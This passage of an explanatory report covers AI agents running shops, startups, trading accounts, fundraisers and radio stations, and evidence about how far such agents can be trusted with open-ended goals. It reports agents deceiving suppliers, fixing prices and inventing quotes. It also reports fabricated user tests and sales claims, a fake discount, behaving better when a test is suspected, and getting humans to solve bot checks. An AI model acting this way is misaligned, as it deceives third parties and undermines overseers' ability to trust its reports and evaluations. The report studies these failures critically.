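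Andon Labs attributes Opus 4.8's weaker results to memory problems. At its maximum reasoning setting, the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the harness compacted its history more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, which fits this explanation, but still trailed Opus 4.7. Anthropic's system card, the safety and capability report published with Opus 4.8, reportedly also lists weak resistance to adversarial agents among the model's failings, which fits the payments to fraudsters.

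The results for Claude Fable 5, released in June, also count against the apparent link between misconduct and profit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model went back to deceiving suppliers and was the only one to start cartels in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, yet it finished behind both. In one game it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

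In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to collusion, but it is not conclusive, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time if the two models were equally prone to it. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but its rate of collusive messages per email was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

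### Is the brief to blame?

Every model in the leaderboard comparisons had the same task, but only some lied, so an instruction to maximise profit is not enough by itself to cause misconduct. It might still be necessary, or might make misconduct more likely in models already inclined to it. According to the prompt, only the agent's balance matters, and each refund reduces it. *TechRepublic* makes a related point about firms, where an agent with a hard target and no easy way to escalate a problem may learn that complaints and ethical limits do not change the outcome.

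Commentators disagree about what the results show. Some argue that "whatever it takes" sounds like permission, and that an honest model may reasonably bluff in a game, as people do in Diplomacy. Others reply that a developer who relies on a model's own values, rather than on strict obedience, should expect the model to act on those values even when its instructions are badly worded. If the runs are meant to test the model, the second view seems stronger, because a real operator could easily write the same sentence without meaning to authorise fraud. But the first group is right that these runs are weak evidence of how a model would behave if an operator asked only for "a profit".

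The best way to settle this would be to keep the model fixed and change the instructions. One group of runs would keep the current wording, a second would tell the agent to make as much profit as possible by honest means, and a third would tell it to make $5,000 and that more has no value. If the second group behaved well, a sentence of guidance would be enough to fix much of the problem. If an agent in the third group kept lying after making $5,000, the main cause could not be that the original instructions never said how much profit was enough.

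There is some evidence that language models handle upper limits badly. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave models simple, long-running tasks, some of which required keeping a quantity near a target. The models stayed on target throughout some trials. In others, they started well but then began raising the quantity as if more were always better, even though the instructions set a limit, and they usually did not recover. These tasks were far simpler than running a shop, so it is uncertain whether an agent given a profit cap would drift in the same way over a simulated year.

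Training explains the differences between models better than the wording of their instructions does. Over a few releases, Anthropic's models were deceptive, mostly stopped, and then started again, all under the same brief. OpenAI's Astra and GPT-6 Sol also behaved differently from each other, though they belong to the same generation. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave if their training rewarded it, and that they rationalise what they do. The claim about rewards is plausible, but vending results cannot identify which part of training is responsible.

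An agent may avoid misconduct on principle or because it could be punished. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, its reasoning usually mentioned the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about integrity. Fable 5 colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. If its speculation is right, an agent could behave worse where monitoring is weaker.

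### Agents that know they are in a test

Many of these agents realised that the shop was not real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". Fable 5 used the simulation as an excuse for skipping the payment, so it might treat real customers better.

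Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) placed models in a test designed to tempt them to cheat, then added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The task did not involve shops, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Still, for a model like Fable 5.2, a good record in an obvious test may overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

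Fable 5.2 finished 12th in its own year of running the vending machine. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the agent recognised the benchmark and remembered from the original paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It was partly right, since Andon Labs' public description mentions both. But it became so wary that it placed only small orders and missed wholesale discounts, so its low score reflects its suspicion as much as its business skill.

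Developers could help by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the vending results for test awareness, even roughly.

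Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of the broken truces and invented quotes. The two findings are compatible, because a model can deceive rarely across a broad audit and often in a competitive game scored on money. According to TechFeed, Petersson does not accept that misconduct is harmless if the model knows it is in a simulation, because nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

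### From a simulated shop to a live one

A vending agent's suppliers are other language models, which can't sue, warn each other about a dishonest buyer or remember one from the previous year. Agents in the Arena can report each other for unfair behaviour, but there is no antitrust authority. Real businesses risk legal action and a bad reputation, and an agent that took those risks seriously might lie less, but it might also hide its lies better.

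The simulated customers are simplified too. AutoVend's demand model draws on 220,128 real sales. In a test on later data, its total sales volume came within 0.7% of the real figure, but its errors for individual machines in individual weeks added up to 47% of sales. The researchers had no data to validate how customers respond to prices, so they assumed the elasticities. An agent that does well by learning those assumed responses may have learned something false about real shoppers.

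Operators can also surround an agent with instructions and controls that a benchmark omits. Claude World, a site for users of Claude Code, argues that the tool's system prompt and Claude's training restrain Opus 4.6 during normal use. That may be true of coding, which rarely involves a supplier the agent could mislead. A purchasing agent deals with suppliers every day, so its employer would need to compare the prices it quotes in negotiations with the prices it paid.

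The published comparisons also don't include a record of how human shopkeepers behave. People bluff about rival quotes too, and some illegally fix prices. The simulations therefore show that some agents will do these things when told to maximise profit, but not whether replacing a human manager with such an agent would make a business more or less honest.

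## Are people handing whole companies to agents?

Andon Labs wrote the briefs for its own shops and paid for their mistakes. Several startups now sell a similar service to the public, with agents building and running a business for a monthly fee. Thousands of people appear to be paying, but there is almost no evidence that the businesses make money, and the best early figure is $50 a month.

The best-documented service is Polsia, which Ben Broca (also known as Ben Cera) launched in December 2025 and runs without employees. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Polsia had 10,000 paying customers, in an article on one-person firms that Mint reprinted as *The rise of million-dollar companies with just one employee*.

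### What Polsia does each night

A customer describes an idea, and Polsia sets up a web server, a database, an email address and an advertising account for it. In Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, an interview recorded on 26 February 2026, Broca said that a "CEO agent" evaluates the business every night and decides whether it most needs engineering, marketing or support. A specialised agent then carries out one task, such as adding a feature or sending sales emails to strangers. Broca told Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, that Polsia emails the customer a report on the work done and the plan for the next day.

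Polsia's subscription costs $49 a month, or about $1.09 a task, and covers the nightly task plus 15 others that the customer can request at any time. Polsia also takes 20% of the business's revenue. Broca raised the price from $29 because he was losing too much money on each customer. Digi24's *Companiile cu venituri de milioane de dolari care au un singur angajat*, a Romanian summary of the Journal's report, says he ran at a loss while using Anthropic's Claude to serve customers and has since moved to open models from China.

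Advertising takes one click. The customer sets a budget, starting at $10 a day, and an agent writes the pitch, generates a video of someone recommending the product, places it on Facebook and replaces it if it does badly. In one such ad, a man who says he runs an air-conditioning company credits a product called Doro with keeping his phone ringing. He is almost certainly an AI-generated character and not a real customer. Doro's owner may not have asked for a false testimonial or even known about it.

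Broca may not know either. When the interviewer, Andrew Warner, asked about an email promoting a tool for finding cheap Teslas, Broca said he had no time to look at every business. Bloomberg Adria's *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026) brings up the people who receive these emails and ads, and the question of who holds their data. Willison had the same concern about the suppliers and officials who dealt with the Stockholm café.

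Customers can start without a business idea. Broca estimated that 30% to 40% choose "Surprise me", which has an agent research them online and invent a suitable business. When he tried it during the interview, the agent proposed Foundry, a service that runs companies autonomously, and listed Polsia as its main competitor. It then posted on Twitter that Foundry "runs the whole company", before it had built a landing page. On the free plan, the only product a customer gets is the landing page.

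### The agent that raised $30 million

Polsia is best known for raising its own funding. Broca wrote on Product Hunt, a product-launch site, that his agent had told him it needed more computing power and suggested raising money, so he gave it access to his inbox for 14 days. On 22 May, Polsia announced that it had raised $30 million. Noqta's *Polsia Raises $30M as Its AI Autonomously Runs 7,600 Businesses* (2026) quotes Broca's claim that he "just showed up for signatures". Chowdhry's *Polsia* attributes the $250 million valuation to Broca's own LinkedIn post.

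Broca told Warner that the campaign was his "first sort of marketing stunt", planned to win attention for the platform. He also said investors would talk to him after the agent had answered their questions. The agent does seem to have handled much of the correspondence, but Broca's account is poor evidence that it decided on its own to seek more resources, which is the behavior Omohundro predicted in 2008.

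The phrase "zero employees" also needs some qualification. Broca told Garfinkle that he uses a law firm and an infrastructure company as a "virtual team". SANA's *شركة ناشئة "بلا موظفين" تجمع 30 مليون دولار وتثير جدلاً واسعاً*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, mentions doubts that a company without employees is realistic, because people may still be supervising its systems.

### Whose revenue is it?

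Polsia's reported growth is spectacular, but every number below seems to come from Broca, his agent or his public dashboard. Product Hunt's *Polsia* (2026) carries his launch text, and henrythe9th's *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI* takes most of its figures from Polsia's own agent.

| Date in 2026 | Companies or customers | Annualised revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Over 500 companies | Over $450,000 | Product Hunt |
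| 26 February | Hundreds of companies | $679,000 | Mixergy |
| March | Not given | $4.5 million | Garfinkle |
| Probably spring | 5,943 active companies | $6.3 million | henrythe9th |
| 22 May | Over 7,600 businesses | Approaching $10 million | Noqta, Chowdhry |
| July | 10,000 paying customers | $10 million expected for the year | Mint |

Garfinkle wrote that she is sceptical of all revenue claims by AI startups. One reason to doubt Polsia's revenue figure is that it has had at least two meanings. In February, Broca said it counted all the money flowing through the platform, including subscriptions, extra tasks, advertising and customers' own sales. Polsia's agent told Warner that it was running 50 ad campaigns with a combined budget of $780 a day, or about $285,000 a year. If the revenue figure includes all of that ad money, ad budgets made up about 40% of it. Polsia passes ad money on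 at cost, so it keeps none of that portion.

Later, the agent told henrythe9th that the $6.3 million was revenue flowing through the companies on the platform. If that means the companies' own sales, the average company was taking in about $88 a month, more than the best one had earned in February. More likely, the agent described the figure loosely. If every active company paid for a subscription, subscriptions alone would bring in $3.5 million a year, more than half of the total.

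The only direct evidence on the companies' earnings comes from Warner, who asked how much the platform's most successful company was making. Broca said about $50 a month. After Polsia's 20% share, the owner would keep about $40, which doesn't cover the $49 subscription, and so would lose about $9 a month before any spending on ads.

Most of the companies were only a few weeks old at the time, as Broca pointed out, and new businesses rarely earn much in their first month. Some may have done far better since. He expected customers' sales to exceed subscription revenue eventually, but we can't tell from the later figures in the table whether they have, unless the agent's description of the $6.3 million is right.

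Evidence on survival is just as limited. Polsia's agent claimed 85% "M2 retention", presumably the share of customers still there in their second month. If 15% of the remaining customers left every month, 38% would be left after six months and 14% after a year. Departures may well slow, since the least committed customers tend to leave first. The agent would not give retention for six months, and few customers could have been there that long. In any case, retention counts everyone who keeps using Polsia, including people who pay for months for a company that has no customers.

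The agent's other figures are hard to reconcile. It reported 3,627 daily users sending about 15 messages each, or about 54,000 messages a day, but it also reported 16,325 messages for one day. The figures may come from different dates, or the agent may have got one wrong. Broca once had to correct it when it nearly made up a link to his calendar.

Even the lower count, about 4.5 messages per daily user, suggests that many owners are not leaving the agents to run their companies alone. High engagement may be a sign that Broca's revenue is stable, as he claims, but a customer who writes to the agents several times a day is managing them.

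### What a share of revenue rewards

Broca argues that taking 20% aligns his interests with his customers', because he makes more money when they do. He says this led him to make the agent that owners talk to more "combative", since owners tend to keep asking for new features. If a company has no users, the agent may question whether another feature would help and suggest marketing instead. Polsia loses some sales of extra tasks this way, so the incentive seems to do some good.

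But Polsia takes its share from revenue rather than profit. Suppose an owner spends $300 a month on ads, which bring in $250 of sales (the figures are invented). The owner keeps $200 of the sales and so loses $100 on the ads. Polsia takes $50 and loses nothing, because the owner paid for the ads. Polsia therefore benefits from any spending that raises sales, even if the owner loses money on it. The main protection is that the owner sets the budget. A share of profit would make Polsia bear part of the cost, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as profit.

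Polsia's 20% share also matters less than it appears while sales are low, because it exceeds the $49 subscription only when a company takes in more than $245 a month. Below that level, Polsia gets most of its money from people who keep paying and buying extra tasks, whether or not their companies succeed. Broca says that the subscription roughly covers his costs and that customers will leave if nobody makes money within three months. That limits how long he can rely on payments from disappointed customers, though less so if new ones keep signing up.

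Customers pay by the hour for a newer feature, God Mode. They set a timer for between one hour and seven days, and the agent plans and completes one task after another. "I keep going until the timer runs out or you stop me," the agent wrote in its announcement. One hour costs $19. A full week costs up to about $1,000, or just under $6 an hour, which is as much as 20 months of the subscription. The price is the same whether or not the work brings in sales.

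### What customers ask for

The requests that Polsia accepts vary a great deal in how open they are. In the terms of the first section, they sort roughly like this:

| Request | Means | End point | Sufficient level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix this bug" | Narrow | Yes, when the bug is gone | Yes, one fix |
| "Build my software idea" | Wide | A first version, if the customer defines one | A working product |
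| "Find customers for my existing business" | Wide | None | Not stated |
| "Surprise me" | Very wide, including the choice of business | None | Not stated |
| God Mode | Wide | Yes, when the timer runs out | Not stated |

Customers seem to ask mainly for a product or for help with marketing, and few if any ask for a particular sum of money. Broca's own success story was about building a product. An early customer who had planned to pay a software agency $30,000 used Polsia instead and became one of its most active users. Broca praised what the customer had learned to do and complained that he was adding too many features, but didn't mention any sales.

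When a sum did come up in the interview, it was a step toward a larger one. Broca imagined a customer who makes $1,000 a month, is pleased with it, and wants more. He was planning a "fund" for that customer, at about $200 a month, which would run five companies at once and replace those that failed. A platform that takes a share of revenue has a reason to encourage the rising aspirations that Simon described, because it earns no more from a customer who decides that $1,000 is enough.

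A guide by Noqta to Polsia and its rival NanoCorp says that the owner of an autonomous company sets its mission and pays for it, and the system then works toward a goal such as "maximize revenue, prevent bankruptcy, grow the user base". Of these, only preventing bankruptcy has a point at which the system has done enough. The guide describes the owner's role as closer to a shareholder's than a manager's. It explains how such companies are meant to work, which is much weaker evidence than a customer's accounts would be.

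### Andon Labs opens its platform

On 14 September 2026, Andon Labs released Pion for use in other people's businesses. The company uses the same software to run its own vending machines, shop, café and radio stations. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the user only has to set a general direction. A supervising agent, Andonos, then keeps the other agents on course and sends the user updates. The agents can use a secure computer terminal, email, a phone, a web browser and banking services.

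Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs offers some teams grants to test it. Andon Labs is more candid about results than most sellers and acknowledges that the businesses on Pion still lose money.

Andon Labs says in its launch post, translated in *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, that it wants to find out when AI systems will be able to acquire resources on their own and what will happen when they can. It says a company controlled by a person and run by a well-behaved model could make goods much cheaper, but a misaligned model could run one to collect money for its own ends. It expects blunders such as the email to the FBI to disappear as models improve, but says calculated misconduct such as collusion may get worse. The company is opening Pion to outsiders to allow "many more real-world experiments" than it could run itself,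 as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The launch tweet was worded less cautiously, with an invitation to find out how much Pion could make running other companies and a promise that "the agents do the rest".

Outside operators choose the goals for Pion, and some may ask it to make as much money as possible. In Andon Labs' simulations, several models given that goal fixed prices and lied. Andon Labs calls automated monitoring its highest priority, and outside businesses will test that monitoring on goals the company didn't choose. At the start of October, Pion was about three weeks old, too new to show how much outside businesses earn with it.

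### A startup with one human founder

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried staffing a company with agents in 2025, and described the experiment in Wired and his podcast *Shell Game*. He wasn't selling a service for doing this, though he did need a good story. His co-founders and employees at the company, HurumoAI, were all agents with names, voices and jobs. They mostly did nothing until something prompted them, and then had trouble stopping. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the $30 of credit he had bought for them. The agent serving as chief technology officer also reported user tests that never took place.

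Meetings became useful once a human collaborator wrote software that let Ratliff limit how many times each agent spoke. After about three months, HurumoAI had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, a web app that wastes time online on the user's behalf and reports back. The agents still needed a person to start them, stop them and check whether their reports were true.

### Telling use from advertising

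The claim that agents successfully run whole companies is still mostly advertising, but people do use these services. Even if Broca's count of paying customers is several times too high, thousands have handed agents some of the work of starting a business. They seem to use the services much like a website builder combined with a marketing agency, and many direct the work closely.

The growth of one-person businesses can make that claim look stronger than it is. Digi24 cites an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which found thousands of solo operators with more than $1 million in revenue, twice as many in 2025 as in 2023. One of Digi24's examples, Troy Johnson, used AI to write an app about credit-card benefits and makes about $3,000 a month from it. These people use AI to help run their own businesses, and the figures don't show how many would do as well if they left the decisions to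 an agent. The cautious firms in Pan's production survey had mostly decided against trying that.

Polsia could settle much of this with records it already holds, since Broca says the revenue of every business on the platform passes through it. It could have an outside auditor report in September on every business created in March 2026, including those that have closed. For each one, the report would give the number of buyers unconnected to the owner, the revenue after refunds, and what the owner had left after ads, fees and Polsia's share. It would also count the owner's messages and extra tasks, to show whether the agents ran the company or the owner ran it through them.

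Closed companies have to stay in the count because the planned fund would automatically replace those that fail, so an owner could have five active companies all year even if none lasted three months. The standard for success need not be high. Without ads, an owner breaks even at about $61 a month in sales. If 1% of the businesses claimed in May made their owners $1,000 a month after costs, Polsia could point to 76 successes.

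## What happens when agents are told to grow a trading account or an audience?

Some operators give agents a goal that comes down to one number, such as the money in a trading account, a follower count or total donations, whereas a company has to balance customers, costs and staff. These numbers have no natural upper limit.

So far, few agents have done well enough to raise the question of stopping. The trading agents mostly lost money, and the agents that tried to build an audience relied heavily on people who came to watch an AI.

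### Truth Terminal

An early example, Truth Terminal, attracted both an audience and money. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and developer in New Zealand, trained a language model partly on his own conversations with chatbots and had it write posts for an X account of that name. The posts were crude, funny and often about a joke religion. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, an unknown person created GOAT, a cryptocurrency named after the religion, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Speculators pushed the coin's total value above $1 billion in November, and the tokens people had sent to Truth Terminal's wallet were worth more than $1 million on paper.

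The model wrote the jokes, but people did nearly everything else. According to press reports at the time, Ayrey screened the posts before they went out and controlled the wallet. The model had nothing to sell, so the money came from Andreessen's gift and from traders betting that other traders would pay more.

As far as is known, Ayrey did not set the model a sum of money to reach. The model posted about wanting money, but it had learned to be provocative, so those posts are weak evidence that it had any goal, let alone one with a limit.

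### Alpha Arena

The research lab Nof1 began a live trading contest called Alpha Arena on 18 October 2025. It gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, with no human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* asks whether a model can trade systematically "with minimal guidance".

ALGOGENE, a site about algorithmic trading, gives an unconfirmed text of the prompt. In that version, the agents traded contracts that track the prices of six coins, borrowing to enlarge their bets to 10 to 20 times the money staked. At 10 times, a 3% rise in a coin earns 30% of the stake, and a 10% fall loses all of it. For every position, the agent had to set a price for taking its profit and a condition for accepting a loss. If this text is right, the prompt required a point at which the profit on each trade was enough,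 but set no such point for the whole account, because the agent was free to put the profit from one trade into the next.

The first season ended on 3 November with these balances, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
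| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the six accounts lost about 30% of their money. ForkLog adds that the contest's own website showed even worse figures. In *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*, Malik (2025) pointed out that all four losing models came from US companies. Readers might conclude from this that Chinese models trade better.

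Grok 4.2 won the next season with a 12% return and GPT-5.1 came second, so the two companies that had finished last in the first season took the top two places. ForkLog reported that by 8 December, with trading still going on, only Grok 4.2 was in profit. Both models were newer than the ones in the first season, so improvement may explain the reversal, but it could also have been luck.

Sixteen days is far too short a time to separate skill from luck. Suppose a strategy earns 10% a year on average, and its yearly return typically differs from that average by 20 percentage points. The typical error in the measured average shrinks with the square root of time, so it takes 16 years for the average gain to reach twice that error (10/20 × √16 = 2). Leverage makes a contest's results more dramatic but doesn't shorten the wait, because it multiplies the gains and the swings equally.

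The six accounts were also not independent tests, because all the models traded the same coins over the same two weeks. One correct guess about the market's direction could have decided the ranking. ALGOGENE's version of the prompt also told agents to hold a position until it met an exit condition, which would keep the number of separate bets small.

Agents have done little better in broader academic benchmarks. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested agents on US shares, mainland Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, with hourly and daily trading. Most had poor returns and managed risk badly, and their performance depended heavily on market conditions. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had agents manage a portfolio of several assets using live prices, and found that strong results on ordinary model tests did not carry over to trading.

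*When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced an arena where every agent starts with the same capital and trades at the same time each day. The arena had run for only two months when the paper appeared, but its designers intend to keep it going. Several years of results could provide evidence that Alpha Arena's seasons are too short to provide.

### How a target changes the last day

Suppose a contest ends tonight and every agent started with $10,000 (the figures are invented). One operator told its agent to maximise its return. Another told its agent to reach a 5% gain and then hold. Each agent can do nothing or make one of two bets:

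- The large bet has an even chance of winning $3,000 or losing $2,800, for an expected gain of $100.
- The bad bet has an even chance of winning $300 or losing $2,000, for an expected loss of $850.

| Balance this morning | Told to maximise its return | Told to reach 5%, then hold |
|---|---|---|
| $10,600 | Makes the large bet | Holds |
| $10,300 | Makes the large bet | May make either bet |

With $10,600, the second agent has passed its $10,500 target and has no reason to take risks. With $10,300, it will miss the target if it holds, while either bet gives it a 50% chance of reaching it. If its only goal is to reach the target, it has no reason to prefer the large bet to the bad one, even though the bad one is $950 worse on average. The maximising agent would never take the bad bet. A target therefore gives the agent no reason to take risks after reaching it, but can lead it to take more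 when it is just short. The operator can fix most of this by also limiting losses, for example to $200 a day.

DeepSeek had no target for its account in Alpha Arena. ForkLog reports that it was at one point up by more than $13,000, having more than doubled its money. It kept trading and finished up by $489. An agent that had stopped at a 5% gain would have made about $500 with far less risk. Stopping there would have cost Qwen3 Max more than $1,700 of its gain, though, so one season can't show whether agents earn more with a target or without one. The published balances don't show whether DeepSeek ever considered stopping, or whether the four losing models had ever been 5% ahead.

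### AI Village

The longest public record of agents seeking money and attention comes from AI Village, which AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run since April 2025. The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming what they did. AI Digest began with four. They share a group chat, and the organisers give them a new goal every week or few weeks. AI Digest keeps a timeline of these goals, which include:

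| Goal | Agent hours | Amount that counts as enough | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, 2025 | 66 | None | $1,984 |
| Share a story with 100 people in person | 48 | 100 people | About 25 came |
| Make the most profit from a merchandise store | 31 | None, except beating the others | $126 for the winner |
| Start a blog and build an audience | 48 | None | No subscriber total published |
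| Raise money for charity, 2026 | 93 | None | $510 |

In the first fundraiser, the agents chose Helen Keller International and later added the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, setting up a donation page, running a Twitter account and sending out a press release. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the agents as poor at setting priorities. They spent much of their time on documents and progress trackers, and visitors to the chat easily distracted them with games of Wordle and requests for travel plans. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for no clear reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors but made up an address for it, which a person had to point out.

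A year later, the organisers set the same goal for newer models, and the total fell by about three quarters. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, says the main reason was a smaller audience, since viewers had given most of the money in 2025. An AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The organisers had also closed the chat to the public, so viewers could no longer help the agents when they got stuck. The newer agents built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but GPT-5.4 gained barely ten Twitter followers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds. The donation total therefore depended on public curiosity at least as much as on the agents' ability.

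The merchandise contest had a more basic measurement problem, because the agents misread their own sales. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Claude Opus 4 ended with 40 orders and o3 with none, while Gemini never managed to list a product. Claude wrote that summary, which carries a warning that it may contain errors. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reports that an organiser checked the accounts and found 24 orders for Opus, 8 for o3 and 4 for Gemini. Together, the four stores made $255 in profit.

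In principle, an agent only needs to earn one dollar more than the runner-up to win a contest for the most profit. These agents couldn't have aimed for that, since they didn't know how much they themselves had sold. Opus also published more than 25 promotional articles, some advertising a 38.5% discount that did not exist. The agent o3 discovered this by going through Opus's checkout, then announced it in an article of its own.

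For the blogging goal, the organisers told each agent to "grow your own audience" but set no numerical target (AI Digest, *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere*, 2025). The agents published posts and attracted some thoughtful readers. Several then dropped the goal for days to help o3 repair faulty automation. Without subscriber counts, nobody can tell how large an audience they built.

### Andon Labs' radio stations

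Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop, put Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in charge of one radio station each (*We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened*, 2026). The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that each model started with the same prompt and $20, controlled the music, schedule and finances, and had to find its own sponsors.

According to Barrett Media (2026), the agents were told to build a radio personality and turn a profit, and their stations took in a few hundred dollars combined over roughly six months. If the total was $300, each of the four stations took in about $12.50 a month. Gemini sold the only real sponsorship, for $45. Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air.

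As with the shops, almost any profit would have satisfied this brief. None of the stations is reported to have set itself a profit target. Claude tried to quit, but nothing in Barrett Media's account indicates that it did so because it had earned enough.

### Unwanted email and blocked accounts

These experiments often burdened outsiders more than participants. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the Claude agents in AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025, and most of these contained errors or falsehoods. Many of the intended recipients never received them because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

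That December, the organisers told the agents to "do random acts of kindness", with no numerical target, and the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the village's public logs to reconstruct how one agent, Claude Opus 4.5, emailed the programmer Rob Pike on Christmas Day. It found his address in the record of a change he had made to some public code. It had emailed two other well-known programmers in the previous half hour and numbered each email as a completed act. After emailing Pike, it began looking for a fourth person. Pike replied furiously in public. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) says the agents changed course after two other recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained.

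AI Digest then instructed the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Its co-creator Adam Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but conceded that the change should have come sooner. Willison objected that no person had reviewed the messages, and he later made the same objection to the Stockholm café. He also understood why an instruction was necessary, since an agent with a web browser could sign up for a new email account if it lost the old one.

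By the 2026 fundraiser, the organisers had adopted something close to the review he wanted. In *$320 Raised for MSF!*, one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), describes a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. The agents could request permission through a special tool, but a bug lost all the requests on the tool's first day.

The agents directed much of their promotion at other AIs instead. On ClawPrint, a small agent blogging site with 37 writers, Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky traces this habit to the week before the fundraiser, when the agents were talking to outside agents, though the new rule may have encouraged it. Few of those comments can have reached anyone who could donate.

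Ordinary platforms were better defended. Reddit suspended o1 as a bot before it had enough approval from other users to post freely, and Reddit's automatic moderator later removed every post o3 made about its store. Hacker News also blocked o3. Twitter suspended Gemini in June 2025, around the time Gemini accidentally posted its own password, and by the last day of the first fundraiser both of the team's Twitter accounts were suspended or inaccessible, according to AI Digest. Agents could still get past some defences because viewers were willing to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. The Claude agents had earlier refused to tick a box saying they were not robots, but they asked viewers for this help during the store contest.

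### What happened when agents passed a mark

The clearest case of agents exceeding a target they had set themselves comes from the 2026 fundraiser. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) quotes the organisers' message, which set no total. The agents found a figure of $232 on an old page, mistook it for the previous year's result and made it their target. They celebrated when they beat it, then kept raising money. When the organisers told them that the real figure was $1,984, they raised their target to more than $2,000, which gemini-3-1-pro publicised in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*

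This looks like the rising aspiration that Simon described, but the agents had good reasons to continue. Their instructions were to raise as much as they could, and their donation page had a goal of $5,000 (AI Village, 2026). An agent with limited ambition could reasonably have treated $232 as a milestone and $5,000 as enough. The total never got near either of the higher figures.

After the first fundraiser, the agents themselves chose the goal of sharing a story with 100 people, which shows they could pick a finite target. They drew only a quarter of that number, so nobody learned whether they would have stopped at 100. In 2026, GPT-5.4 spent the last days of the fundraiser changing "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of web pages. The campaign was almost $1,500 short of the record, so GPT-5.4 was stopping because the campaign was ending, not because it had raised enough.

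## How far are agents trusted to pursue research agendas?

Research is open-ended because most answers raise new questions. AI companies now use agents for much of the work of AI research, and some agents run experiments for days with little help. But in each case below, people chose at least the general subject. Agents did badly in the most careful test of whether they can decide for themselves what would answer a question.

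### Four levels of delegation

Suppose a researcher is interested in why language models invent facts. She could hand an agent any of these four jobs:

| Level | What she might ask for | What she decides | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an experiment | "Train these two models and compare their error rates" | The experiment | How to carry it out |
| Improving a given measure | "Lower the error rate on this test" | The measure | Which experiments to run |
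| Answering a given question | "Why do models invent facts?" | The question | What evidence would answer it |
| Choosing the question | "Find something worth studying about language models" | At most the field | What to study |

The agent has more discretion in each row than in the row above, but more discretion doesn't always mean a less definite stopping point. An experiment is over once the agent has run it. A question also has a stopping point, although someone has to judge when the evidence is strong enough. An error rate can nearly always go lower, so an agent improving a measure has no stopping point unless the researcher sets a target.

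*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most tests of research agents, the goal is to improve a fixed measure. A program can score such tests cheaply and consistently. Agents have beaten human experts on some of them, including one on training a small language model as efficiently as possible.

### The AI Scientist

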